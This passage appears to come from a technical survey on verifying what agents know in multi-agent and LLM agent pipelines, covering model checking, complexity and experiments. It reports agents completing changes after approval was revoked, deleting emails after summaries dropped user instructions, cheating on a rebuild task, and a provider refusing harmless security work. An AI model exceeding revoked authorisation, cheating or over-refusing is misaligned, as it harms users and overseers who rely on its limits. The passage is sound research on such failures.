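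Bickford and colleagues use another method, which doesn't need a finite model. They use a system called Nuprl to prove that a program meeting the specification exists. In Nuprl, such a proof must show how to construct the program, so they can extract the program from the proof. But a person has to help build the proof.

An agent with the right test can still fail if it acts on the result too late, as with a lease that runs out while a model writes its tool call. In the MCK manual, a robot must stop between positions 2 and 4, using a sensor that may be wrong by one. Halting as soon as the sensor reads 3 or more is correct. Another version of the program uses the same test but takes one extra step to leave its loop. In one run of that version, the sensor reads 3 at position 4 and the robot halts at position 5.

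### Earlier decisions in consensus protocols

In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) used MCK to look for wasted time in published protocols. They mainly studied simultaneous Byzantine agreement, in which each of n agents starts with a preferred value and up to t of them may fail. The working agents must all decide on the same value in the same round, and some agent must have started with that value.

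This resembles the simultaneous switch to build 8, but it is achievable because the agents work in synchronized rounds and only faulty agents' messages go missing. Earlier theory had established that an agent may choose a value once the working agents have common knowledge that some agent started with it. (Strictly, this is common belief, because an agent may not know whether it is faulty.) The open question was how early each protocol reaches that point.

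In FloodSet, a textbook protocol, every agent repeatedly broadcasts all the values it has seen and decides on the lowest after round t + 1, where t is the maximum number of agents that may fail. Alpturer and colleagues used MCK to check whether common knowledge takes that long when agents fail by crashing. If t is at least n − 1, where n is the number of agents, they can decide after round n − 1. With three agents, of which two may crash, they need two rounds instead of three. By then, either some round has passed without a crash, so all the survivors have seen the same values, or at least n − 1 agents have crashed, so at most one is left to decide.

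They then varied what the agents keep track of:

| Each agent also keeps | Effect on simultaneous decisions |
|---|---|
| the number of messages it received this round | it can decide at once if the only message was its own |
| this number and the previous one | no further gain |

The second result was less obvious because earlier work had shown that remembering both numbers does help when agents may decide at different times. Extra memory helps an agent only if it resolves uncertainty about something the decision depends on.

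For agents that may decide at different times, they gave MCK a single knowledge-based program. Roughly, an agent decides 0 if it prefers 0 or knows that somebody has decided 0, and it decides 1 if it knows that nobody is deciding 0. With a minimal message format, an agent that doesn't hear of a 0 has to wait until time t + 1 before deciding 1. If agents that prefer 1 also announce this every round, the agent can decide 1 as soon as the number of announcements exceeds n minus the current time. The knowledge test is the same in both cases, but the concrete test depends on the message format, so a team that changes the format should work out the concrete tests again.

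The checks covered at most six agents. Alpturer and colleagues used them to form hypotheses. Together with other colleagues, they later proved the FloodSet and counting results for any number of agents.

### Undetected collisions in anonymous broadcast

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden worked with an earlier version of MCK, which could check a concrete test but not produce one. They studied a protocol that lets three agents broadcast one-bit messages without revealing who sent what. Each pair of agents shares a secret random bit. Each agent adds its two secret bits to its message, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and announces the result. Every secret bit appears twice in the sum of the three announcements and cancels out, leaving only the sum of the messages.

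Messages sent together can garble each other, so the agents first use the same method to reserve one of three slots. Each sends a 1 in the slot it wants. If two agents want the same slot, their requests cancel and both notice the conflict. If all three want it, the sum is 1, as it is for a single request. If all three then send the message 1, the sum is again 1. Each agent sees what it would have seen as the only sender, so none can know there was a collision.

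Researchers had claimed in the literature that agents would always detect a conflict in one phase or the other. But David Chaum, who invented the protocol, had already pointed out the exception for an odd number of identical messages. A later system based on the protocol added checksums, which catch most collisions between longer messages but still miss a collision of three identical messages.

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden also wanted a concrete test for when an agent knows that exactly one agent has reserved a slot. They guessed a test, asked MCK whether it matched the agent's knowledge, and used each counterexample to improve the guess:

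1. **The slot shows 1, and so does another slot.** This missed a case where two agents ask for slot 3 and the third asks for slot 1. Each of the two sees its own request cancelled, so it knows that only one agent is left to have asked for slot 1.
2. **The first test, or the slot shows 1 and the agent's own request was cancelled.** This missed agents that had asked for nothing.
3. **The second test, or the slot shows 1 and the agent didn't ask for it.** Only two other agents could have asked, and two requests would have cancelled. This test matched.

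The same procedure revealed an unexpected flow of information. Suppose all three agents reserve slot 1 and send 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 0 modulo 2. The first agent sent a 1, so it can work out that exactly one of the other two also sent a 1, but not which one, and the protocol passed the check for anonymity. In other cases the protocol ended without the sender knowing whether its message had got through, much as O doesn't know without a receipt.

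### Checks of LLM pipelines so far

A search of preprints posted since September 2025 turned up no epistemic model check of LLM agents, deployed or not. A single search could easily have missed one, and companies may have run such checks without publishing them.

Ordinary model checking has come closer to deployed systems than epistemic model checking has. Dantas and colleagues describe models whose states include an agent's task, memory and past tool calls, along with facts such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". Some of these models allow the language model to return any output, as Bollig and colleagues do for their opaque steps. To check what agents know as well, a designer would mainly have to specify what each agent observes.

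*Agentproof* (2026) removes much of the work of writing a model. Its software extracts workflow graphs from programs written with four agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and checks rules about the order of steps. In 18 selected workflows, dead ends and missing human approvals were common. Such a check can establish that H approves a build before P publishes it, but not whether P would know if H later changed the decision.

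*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) studies agents that read shared data, spend seconds or minutes generating text, and then act. In one constructed example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to write a booking. The user then changes the date to 21 June, but the agent still books 14 June. Khan used a model checker for temporal properties to produce this kind of failure and three others, in models with two agents and at most four operations. Khan also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, a ByteDance agent application, and out-of-order tool effects in LangGraph. These checks concern whether the data were still current and whether effects happened in the right order, not what an agent could have known.

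An epistemic check of a small model can still help users of such tools. In the seven-state model, it showed that the receipt is the right test for O's report. The remaining claim, that O never has a receipt unless P has read "stop", can be written as `AG (receipt => heard == Stop)`. This formula contains no knowledge operator, so an ordinary model checker can verify it on a larger, more realistic model of the pipeline.

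## How the cost of verification grows

The seven-state model of O, P and a lossy channel fits in a table because it leaves out most of the pipeline. It has no T, S or approval service, P can read only two different messages, and H decides once. Adding the missing parts multiplies the number of states, because each component can be in any of its local states regardless of the others' states.

Suppose five agents have 10 local states each, and 8 channels connect them, each of which is empty or holds one of two messages. The number of combinations is

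**10^5 × 3^8 ≈ 6.6 × 10^8.**

With ten agents and 20 channels, it is

**10^10 × 3^20 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19.**

A program that examined a million combinations a second would take eleven minutes to finish the smaller pipeline and about 1.1 million years to finish the larger one. Ten local states is also a very low number, since an agent that remembers ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024.

### Why decision diagrams help, and when they stop

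The size of a binary decision diagram depends on the variables and how they relate, because the diagram doesn't list the states. Recording which of ten local states an agent is in takes four yes-or-no variables, and recording which of three contents a channel holds takes two. The smaller pipeline therefore needs 36 variables and the larger one 80. The number of variables a little more than doubles, while the number of combinations grows by a factor of about 50 billion.

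A diagram stays small if the checker can test related variables close together. Suppose ten channels each carry one bit, the receivers keep copies, and the checker needs the set of states in which every copy matches its original. If it tests each bit right before its copy, the diagram needs only 30 branching points. If it tests all ten originals first, the diagram needs a separate branch for every combination of their values, and so more than a thousand branching points. When every agent exchanges messages with every other agent, there may be no order that keeps all the related variables together.

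Alpturer and colleagues, who used MCK to study consensus protocols, say that binary decision diagrams tend to work for models with up to 100 or 200 yes-or-no variables. In their protocols, n agents exchange n(n − 1) messages a round. Their model erases old copies of the agents' values after every round solely to remove correlations from the diagrams. MCMAS also stores its states in these diagrams, and Lomuscio and Raimondi note in *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications* that it can need exponential time in the worst case.

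### What a full memory costs

These counts assume that agents use only what they currently observe. With perfect recall, an agent's local state is its whole history of observations. If P makes one of ten possible observations at each step, it has 10^30 possible histories after 30 steps.

Instead of listing the histories, a checker can track the set of states that P cannot rule out. Seven states have only 2^7 = 128 subsets, so this is manageable. But to check whether O knows that P knows something, the checker must also track which of P's sets O cannot rule out. Each further K in front of the formula adds another level of nesting to these sets.

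Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, give the known bound for this method. Let k be the number of nested knowledge operators and m a number proportional to the size of the model. The memory required is polynomial in f(k, m), where

**f(0, m) = m and f(k + 1, m) = 2^f(k, m).**

| Nested K operators | Example | f for m = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H has revoked | 7 |
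| 1 | P knows that H has revoked | 128 |
| 2 | O knows that P knows | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 3 | P knows that O knows that P knows | a number with about 10^38 digits |

This is an upper bound, and a small model will usually need far less computation. But a similar lower bound holds for more than one agent, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in every case. Complexity theorists call such a problem nonelementary, because no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the computation it needs.

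### Complexity by view and operator

Most of the better cases are PSPACE-complete. A program can solve such a problem with memory that grows polynomially with the input, but every known method can take exponential time. Lomuscio and Raimondi prove this for formulas about knowledge and branching time, where agents' knowledge comes from their current observation and the model is described as a set of interacting programs. The problem is also PSPACE-complete without the knowledge operator K, so adding K does not put it in a harder class. The difficulty comes from combining the programs. In *Symbolic Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against CTL\*K Specifications*, Kong and Lomuscio extend MCMAS to a richer logic of time and find that model checking for this logic is also PSPACE-complete.

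The table combines these results with those that Engelhardt and colleagues prove or report for linear time. "Until" is the operator in "P waits until H answers", and "always" and "eventually" are special cases of it.

| View | Operators | Cost | What it means for a pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| current observation, with or without a clock | K, C, until | PSPACE-complete | a checker can handle all four release requirements if the model is small |
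| perfect recall, one agent's knowledge | K, until | PSPACE-complete | "P eventually knows" stays within reach |
| perfect recall, every message broadcast to all at once | K, C, until | PSPACE-complete | cheap, but few pipelines work this way |
| perfect recall with a clock | K, C, next step | PSPACE-complete | a checker can answer questions about a set number of steps ahead |
| perfect recall with a clock, several agents | K, until | nonelementary | an answer always exists but may be unaffordable |
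| perfect recall with a clock, several agents | K, C, until | undecidable | no program can answer every question of this kind |
| perfect recall without a clock | K, C | undecidable | the same, even for questions about the present |

The last row matters for language models because perfect recall without a clock is the standard view closest to a full transcript without timestamps. Using the broadcast row for a shared log, as if all agents read it at once, makes a model much easier to check, but it also creates common knowledge that the real agents lack.

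"Undecidable" means that no single program gives the right answer for every model and formula, though a checker may still settle a particular case. If the model is finite and a job always ends within a fixed number of steps, the job has only finitely many histories, and a checker can in principle go through them all.

Engelhardt and colleagues caution that, in the PSPACE cases, the problem can be PSPACE-hard in the number of states even for a fixed formula, if the formula contains K and agents have perfect recall. For a fixed formula about time alone, the running time grows in proportion to the number of states. Formulas are usually short and models are large, so hardness in the number of states is a bigger practical problem than hardness in the length of the formula.

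Verification is harder still when designers add probabilities or questions about what agents can bring about, as they may want to. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) shows that, under perfect recall, model checking with probabilities becomes undecidable when the time operators can reach arbitrarily far ahead. A company could therefore check a threshold such as "at least 99% likely to be live" over the next ten steps, but no general method can check every such threshold over an unlimited future. A question about what agents can bring about might be whether O and P together can stop a release whatever T does. Dantas and colleagues report that checking such abilities is undecidable for agents with perfect recall who cannot see each other's state, which they consider the realistic case for language-model agents.

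Deriving a program from a knowledge-based program is also difficult. In *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis*, Huang and van der Meyden (2016) note that even deciding whether an implementation exists is intractable in general. They therefore start from specifications that require only a sufficient test for knowledge. For example, O might report only when it has a receipt, even if it could sometimes know earlier. An implementation then always exists, but it may be useless, such as one in which O never reports. They search for better implementations by solving a series of simpler checking problems, some versions of which take polynomial time in the number of states.

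### Run times on consensus protocols

The table gives the times Alpturer and colleagues measured for MCK on FloodSet, in which agents repeatedly broadcast the values they have seen. At most one agent may crash. The first three columns of times are for checking when agents have the common knowledge they need to decide, and the last is for working out the decision test automatically.

| Agents | Values only | Values and a message count | Also the previous count | Working out the test, values only |
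|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 s | 0.09 s | 0.10 s | 0.24 s |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 0.29 s | 5 min 4 s | 0.59 s |
| 4 | 0.67 s | 5.3 s | over 10 min | 2.7 s |
| 5 | 6.2 s | over 10 min | not reported | 26 s |
| 6 | 73 s | over 10 min | not reported | over 10 min |

Each run had a ten-minute limit. In earlier tests, a few more cases finished within five hours, but many of the others ran for as long as two days without finishing. Adding the sixth agent multiplied the time by about twelve. At that rate, a computer a hundred times faster could handle only one more agent in the same time.

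The check also takes longer when more agents might crash. With five agents, it took 6 seconds if one might crash and 72 seconds if all five might. With six agents, it timed out if two or more might crash.

The most useful result for a designer is that, in the row for three agents, remembering one more number raised the time from under a third of a second to five minutes. The number of rounds hardly mattered. With three agents that might all crash, the version with both counts took about four and a half minutes whether it ran for one round or four. Removing a variable that the requirement doesn't need is therefore likely to help more than shortening the run.

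Running time can also grow quickly when a program doesn't refer to common knowledge. Alpturer and colleagues also used MCK to derive tests for agents that may decide at different times, using a program that mentions only what single agents know. With the smallest message format, this took up to three minutes for three agents and timed out for four.

Verification was much faster when it left out knowledge altogether. For another protocol, in which agents track which of the others have failed, MCK timed out with three agents when checking what the agents know. When Alpturer and colleagues checked only whether the protocol meets its requirements about decisions and time, MCK took 2 minutes 5 seconds for five agents, of which four might fail. It used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. They couldn't use this method for the knowledge conditions because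 those involve a fixed point and place K under a negation.

### Checkers that leave knowledge out

*Agentproof*, the March 2026 tool that extracts workflow graphs from agent programs, is much faster still. Its structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. Each state is a position in the graph. For rules about order, the tool combines that position with the state of a small automaton that tracks the rule. The largest combination of graph and automaton in its tests had 24 states. The number of states doesn't multiply as it does in a pipeline of independent agents, because the graph contains no messages in transit and no separate record of what each agent has seen.

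The researchers tried the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. They wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes. Five had structural defects. In one, an email workflow drafted replies to ordinary messages but had no connection to the step that sends them. In another, brainstorming agents took turns with no way to finish. Ten of the 18 had no human approval step, although some of those did low-risk tasks that arguably didn't need one. The tool also found a path on which nobody reviewed a drafted email, which ten random test runs of that workflow had missed. These results show that the tool can find such defects, but they don't measure how common the defects are in deployed systems.

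Its rule language offers no direct way to say that approval must come before deployment, because it has no operators for the past and allows "not" only in rules that forbid an event altogether. One of its sample rules says that after the deployment tool runs, the approval tool must run before the next deployment. A pipeline that released build 7 and asked H afterwards would satisfy this rule. A separate check does cover this case. It deletes every human step from the graph and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable from the start. The check has to recognise the human steps, which for LangGraph it does by looking for the word "human" in a step's name.

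Both multi-agent verification studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed also modeled the whole system as a single automaton rather than as separate agents running at the same time.

### Fitting an agent pipeline into a finite model

Language-model agents break several assumptions that make finite models possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for instance, there are 10^500 possible 100-token notes.

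| What breaks the model | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| free text in messages | replace each text with one of a few categories | false alarms, and no proof that an agent doesn't know something |
| agents created during the run | check up to a fixed number of agents, or prove a cut-off | larger pipelines stay unchecked, or somebody has to prove a theorem |
| tools and workflows that change | check again after each change, or allow only templates checked in advance | delays, or less freedom for the orchestrator |
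| long histories | search only runs up to a chosen length, or keep selected facts instead of the transcript | longer runs stay unchecked, or agents lose knowledge |

Replacing text with categories, such as sorting O's notes into "go", "stop" and "other", is a form of abstraction. If two notes that P can tell apart fall into the same category, P knows less in the model than in reality. As with a shortened memory, a proof that P knows of the revocation still holds for the real pipeline if the model allows everything the real components can do, but a proof that P doesn't know a secret may not.

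A cut-off is a number c with a proof that if the requirement holds for every pipeline with up to c agents, it holds for pipelines with any number of agents. This is ideal for an orchestrator that starts new agents as it runs. Without such a proof, a successful check of a small pipeline can mislead. For example, checking the anonymous broadcast protocol with only two agents would have missed the undetected collision among three. Alpturer and colleagues suggest methods that cover any number of agents for future work.

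For plans that change during the run, Dantas and colleagues suggest templates, each with a proof that covers every way of filling it in. They also suggest contracts between agents. The designer would check O assuming that P's software sends a receipt only after reading "stop", and check P's software separately. Checking two parts with 100,000 states each would then involve 200,000 states instead of 10 billion. Both ideas are still proposals, and the plan-checking systems in the review handled between 5 and 30 actions.

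Simplifying the formulas can help as much as simplifying the model. For formulas about knowledge and the past, earlier bounds on verification time added another exponential for each nested knowledge operator. Cohen and Lomuscio, in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, show that for positive formulas, such as "O knows that P knows of the revocation", the time is polynomial in the size of the system, however deeply the operators are nested. For negative formulas, such as "P must not know the secret", it is exponential. Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2013), in *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, identify another decidable class of formulas, which restricts how knowledge is combined with fixed points and so cannot express any form of common knowledge.

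### Proofs that don't visit the states

A mathematical proof doesn't have to get longer as the number of agents grows. O's report shows why. In the repaired protocol, two facts hold in every state that the system can reach:

1. If P has read "stop", then H has revoked.
2. If O has a receipt, then P has read "stop".

Both are true at the start, when nobody has read or received anything. No step can make either false, because O sends "stop" only after H has revoked, P sends a receipt only after reading "stop", and H cannot undo the revocation.

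If P has read "stop", it has read it in every state it cannot tell apart from the actual one. H has revoked in all of those states (fact 1), so P knows of the revocation. Similarly, if O has a receipt, it has one in every state it cannot tell apart from the actual one. P has read "stop" in all of those states (fact 2) and therefore knows of the revocation in each of them, so **K_O K_P revoked** holds. Adding five hundred agents would not affect this argument unless one of them could forge a "stop" or a receipt.

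The Lean proofs about sinks and the deadlock proofs for agent programs, described earlier, also cover more cases than a checker could list. But a failed proof attempt doesn't show whether the claim is false or the prover missed something, whereas a checker can often produce a run that refutes a false claim. Alpturer and colleagues recommend using MCK to work out a test on the smallest models and check it on slightly larger ones before proving it correct for any number of agents.

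Language models can take over some of this work, because a proof checker applies the same standard whoever wrote the proof. Dantas and colleagues cite a study with an 86% success rate at proving programs correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the evidence from that year closest to pipelines, checks agent workflows in Lean. A language model writes down what each step needs and what it should provide, and Lean checks that earlier steps supply everything a later step needs. The system also tracks which parts of the earlier context each step may see, so it could catch a publishing step that relies on an approval no earlier step supplied.

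Wang and colleagues tested this with five models on 50 hard software problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed the check did 11.94% better on average than those that failed it. The proofs assume that a model given what its step requires can do that step correctly, and they cover a workflow's steps, not messages that cross between agents working at the same time. So they are not yet evidence that language models can prove distributed protocols correct.

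*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between a language model, which proposes a strategy for a group of agents, and a model checker, which accepts the strategy only if it achieves the goal whatever the other agents do. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, this gave the right outcome in 92% of cases and handled system models with up to 50 states and groups of 11 agents. The method concerns what agents can achieve, not what they know, but it might also suit knowledge tests, since MCK took much longer to work out a test than to check one.

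If a language model proves the two facts about O's report, people can rely on the checker to verify the proof. They still have to review the definitions, and especially to check that the list of components that can send "stop" is complete.

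## Whether language models act on what they have been told

The proof about O's receipt shows what P knows, but not what P's language model will do next. The model can write the call that publishes build 7 even when the words "H has revoked the approval of build 7" are in P's context. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

### Knowledge that the agent never works out

Under the formal definition, an agent also knows whatever follows from the sentences in its context. Suppose H writes at 10:24, "I withdraw my approval for every build that uses version 2 of the payment library", and O's note from 10:16 lists version 2 of that library among the parts of build 7. Once both messages are in P's context, P knows that build 7 has lost its approval, because this is true in every run where P has both messages. To act on this, P's model still has to connect two passages that may be thousands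 of words apart.

The prime factors of a large number were an earlier example of this idealisation, which logicians call logical omniscience. In symbols:

**(K φ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → K ψ.**

Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways to weaken this. Two of them resemble what happens in a language model:

- **Awareness**, from Fagin and Halpern, adds a list of the statements that the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows φ if φ is true in every situation it considers possible and φ is also on the list.
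- **Algorithmic knowledge**, from Halpern, Moses and Vardi, gives the agent a procedure that answers "yes", "no" or "?" when asked about φ. The agent knows φ if the answer is "yes". The procedure is sound if it answers "yes" only when K φ holds in the standard sense, and "no" only when K φ doesn't hold.

Awareness describes the library example well, since "Build 7 has lost its approval" follows from P's context but isn't on P's list. But somebody has to write the list, and nobody knows what belongs on it for a language model. Its contents may change with the length of the context or the wording of the request. The logic gives little help, because Halpern and Pucella show that in their most permissive version, an agent's knowledge can be any finite set of statements, and no general law of knowledge holds. The logic can therefore describe any lapse after the fact, but it can't predict which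 lapses a particular model will make.

Algorithmic knowledge fits better, since a model call is a procedure that takes a context and returns an answer. The original framework assumes that the procedure always gives the same answer to the same question, which a language model doesn't. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern and Pucella, extends the framework to randomised procedures. A more serious problem is that nothing guarantees that a language model is sound, meaning that its answers are correct. Even a model that would correctly answer "revoked" if asked may publish when nobody asks, so the procedure to test is the one that chooses the action.

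A designer can also have P's client answer the question instead of the model. If the client searches its full history for a genuine revocation of build 7 and answers "yes" only when it finds one, the procedure is sound. But it would miss the message about the payment library unless someone had programmed it to look up what each build contains.

### Unable to know, told, and able to find out

Santos-Grueiro, who designed the commit-time check for sinks, also measured what agents do without one. Five models each worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change on a local service. In each task, the agent read the relevant records, prepared the change, then wrote it. Its instructions permitted the change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. When the agent's first preparation or write returned, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact the approval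 depended on.

The study varied what the agent could learn about the change. In the silent condition, the agent received no signal. In the notice condition, the result of the preparation included a factual notice of the change. In the status condition, the agent received no notice but had a status tool throughout. Each model faced 36 changes per condition, two for each task. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished its task by making a change it was no longer authorized to make. A separate program identified these runs from the services' logs, without reading anything the models wrote.

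| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Checked the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

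Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused 107 of its 288 runs in this study under a cybersecurity policy that also blocks harmless security work. The provider refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs are not a random sample.

The silent condition mostly measures what agents do when they cannot know about the change. In 22 of the 36 cases, none of the agent's tools could reveal it. The run looked the same to the agent as one in which the approval still stood, so a model that finishes the ordinary run will tend to finish this one too. Sonnet did so in 21 of the 22. In the other 14 cases, the agent could have discovered the change by reading or waiting with its ordinary tools, but Sonnet still went ahead in 9 and GPT in 8. Those runs are more like the status condition.

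The notice puts an agent in the position P was in at 10:29, with the news in its context. GPT, Fable and Sonnet almost always held back the write. Qwen failed to do so in 15 runs, but in 12 of them it had sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive, so it could not have been disregarding the notice.

To separate ignorance from disregard, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs with the same task and change, in which the model had responded identically up to the change and the notice arrived before any write. The notice cut unauthorised completions from 14 to 3 of 22 for Qwen, 32 to 8 of 32 for Gemma, 17 to 0 of 20 for GPT, 15 to 0 of 19 for Fable and 29 to 0 of 34 for Sonnet. The formal account does not cover Gemma's eight remaining failures, in which the model had the notice in its context in time but still completed the task without authorisation.

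With the status tool, the agent and the service together had the knowledge, but a model could use it only if it checked the status. GPT nearly always checked and did almost as well as it did with a notice. Sonnet never ignored a notice in this study, but it checked the status in only a third of the runs and made 22 unauthorised changes. If a designer gives P a tool for looking up A's entries and then treats every revocation as delivered, safety depends on P using the tool consistently, which only one of these five models did. It is better for P's client to do the lookup and put the result in the context.

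Even GPT's habit didn't carry over to another setting. Santos-Grueiro also had the models fix two historical bugs in the software library Requests, using the coding agent OpenHands. They edited the code, tested it, committed it and published it. The release instructions named a status command and told the agent to publish to a separately approved staging area if it lost the approval for production. GPT, Fable and Sonnet made four attempts each in every condition:

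| Condition | Result for the three models together |
|---|---|
| Approval stands, sink checks it | 12 authorised releases to production |
| Silent revocation, sink checks the approval | 11 releases to staging, 1 stop |
| Visible revocation, sink checks the approval | 12 releases to staging |
| Silent revocation, sink checks only the code version | 12 unauthorised releases to production |

When authorisation was silently revoked and the sink checked it, none of the three models looked up the status before first trying to publish. They learned of the revocation when the sink refused, and then mostly responded correctly. All the unauthorised releases passed their software tests. Qwen and Gemma usually failed before reaching publication, even when nothing had changed, so their results provide little evidence about revocation.

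A model that refuses everything can also appear to act on what it has been told. In a third experiment, the models saw an explicit flag that a required fact was no longer valid and had to choose between committing and aborting. GPT committed 4 of 215 flagged changes, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones. Sonnet committed none of the flagged changes and 22 of the harmless ones, while Qwen committed 207 of the flagged changes and all of the harmless ones. In the service study, by contrast, GPT and Sonnet completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed, so a general tendency to abort doesn't explain why they held back in other runs of that study.

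Ordinary benchmarks can miss that an agent acted after its permission was revoked. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change anyway in all twelve runs, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the contents of the database.

### Instructions that disappear in a summary

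P's local state after a summary contains only what the summariser kept, so a model can obey every notice it still sees and yet break an earlier rule that the summary left out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction*, after reports of an agent deleting someone's emails. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

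Before the summary, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction remained. Most of the failures therefore happened because the agent had lost the instruction. However, when the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

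In larger tests with 15 different instructions, the summarisers kept only 17% of the instructions on average. Results varied widely, and GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one setting but under 7% in another. Summarisers did better with short contexts, reaching about 90% on one dataset at 10,000 tokens. When a separate program extracted the user's constraints and attached them to the summary, more than 90% remained.

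Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured actions as well as summaries. Seven models had to follow rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. They never broke the rule when it was in view, but after a single summary they broke it in 30% of runs. For 81 of the runs with a summary, three judging models decided by majority whether the rule was still in the summary. The models being tested broke the rule in 40% of the 63 runs where it was missing and in none of the 18 where it remained. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, which make it more likely that a rule will be lost.

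The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. Chen had models exchange summaries on five tasks, with 15 runs for each combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% violations | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seems reliable when it reads its own summaries, but it breaks the rule in about half of its runs when it reads another model's. If a team tests P's model and then moves the summarising to a cheaper model, the test results may no longer apply.

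Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as "Publish only with H's approval", but by only 6 points for general safety norms, since models often refuse to leak a secret key whether or not a rule forbids it. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which the software didn't summarise, but they rose by 50 points when it was an ordinary user instruction. Copying the rule back into the context after each summary brought violations down to zero.

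Stronger models lose instructions as well. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents hours-long jobs, including rebuilding a program without its source code. Three rules against cheating on this task banned copying, internet access and wrapping the original program. On average, the first compaction summary omitted 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

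Among the models that summarised often enough to judge, the two with the longest context windows had scores that hardly depended on how early the software began to summarise. The agents could reread their own files to find out what they were building, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The same pattern appeared in 44 coding sessions with real users. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, which are the closest to a revocation.

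An agent that loses a rule doesn't necessarily break it. In the rebuilding task, agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so forgetting the rule can't explain why they began. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause the rule to be lost, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to restate the rule against it.

### Old facts that stay in the context

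If the whole transcript is kept, P's context contains both H's approval from 10:00 and the revocation from 10:24, and the model has to work out that the revocation cancels the approval and every plan that rested on it. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) moves this bookkeeping out of the model. A language model classifies each message as one of eight kinds of update, such as an observation or a revision. An ordinary program then records which claims rest on which others and whether each still holds. When a premise no longer holds, the program finds every conclusion that depended on it. For build 7, it would flag the second release at 11:00.

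In one of their tests, a model receives a stream of facts, 35–40% of which are later replaced, and must give the current values. Across five models, the dependency record raised accuracy on simple questions from 46–95% to 94–98%. In these runs, the benchmark supplied the updates in structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract them from plain text, the method still beat ordinary retrieval. The researchers prove that a withdrawal reaches exactly the recorded dependents, but the proof does not cover mistakes in recording dependencies. The design also uses awareness sets as lists that grow when the conversation introduces a new idea, a more practical use than describing the inside of a model.

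### Reaching agreement, and knowing what others know

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested coordination with a classic puzzle about deadlock. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all of them pick up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously and couldn't talk, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13%. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 episodes, and GPT-5.2's result is statistically indistinguishable from that of the random agents.

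The researchers then varied the arrangement for Gemini alone:

| Change | Episodes that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| none | 90% |
| one round of messages before each action | 87% |
| three rounds | 0% |
| five rounds | 5% |
| no messages, but a rule about which fork to take first | 0% |

Every agent saw every message here, and none got lost, so the agents could have common knowledge of what everyone had said. This wasn't much use after one round, because they had all announced their intentions simultaneously and hadn't yet reacted to the clashes. The announcements also weren't binding, and with three rounds, the agents' actions matched their stated intentions 76% of the time. If P tells O that it will stand down, O knows that P said so, but doesn't know that P will do it.

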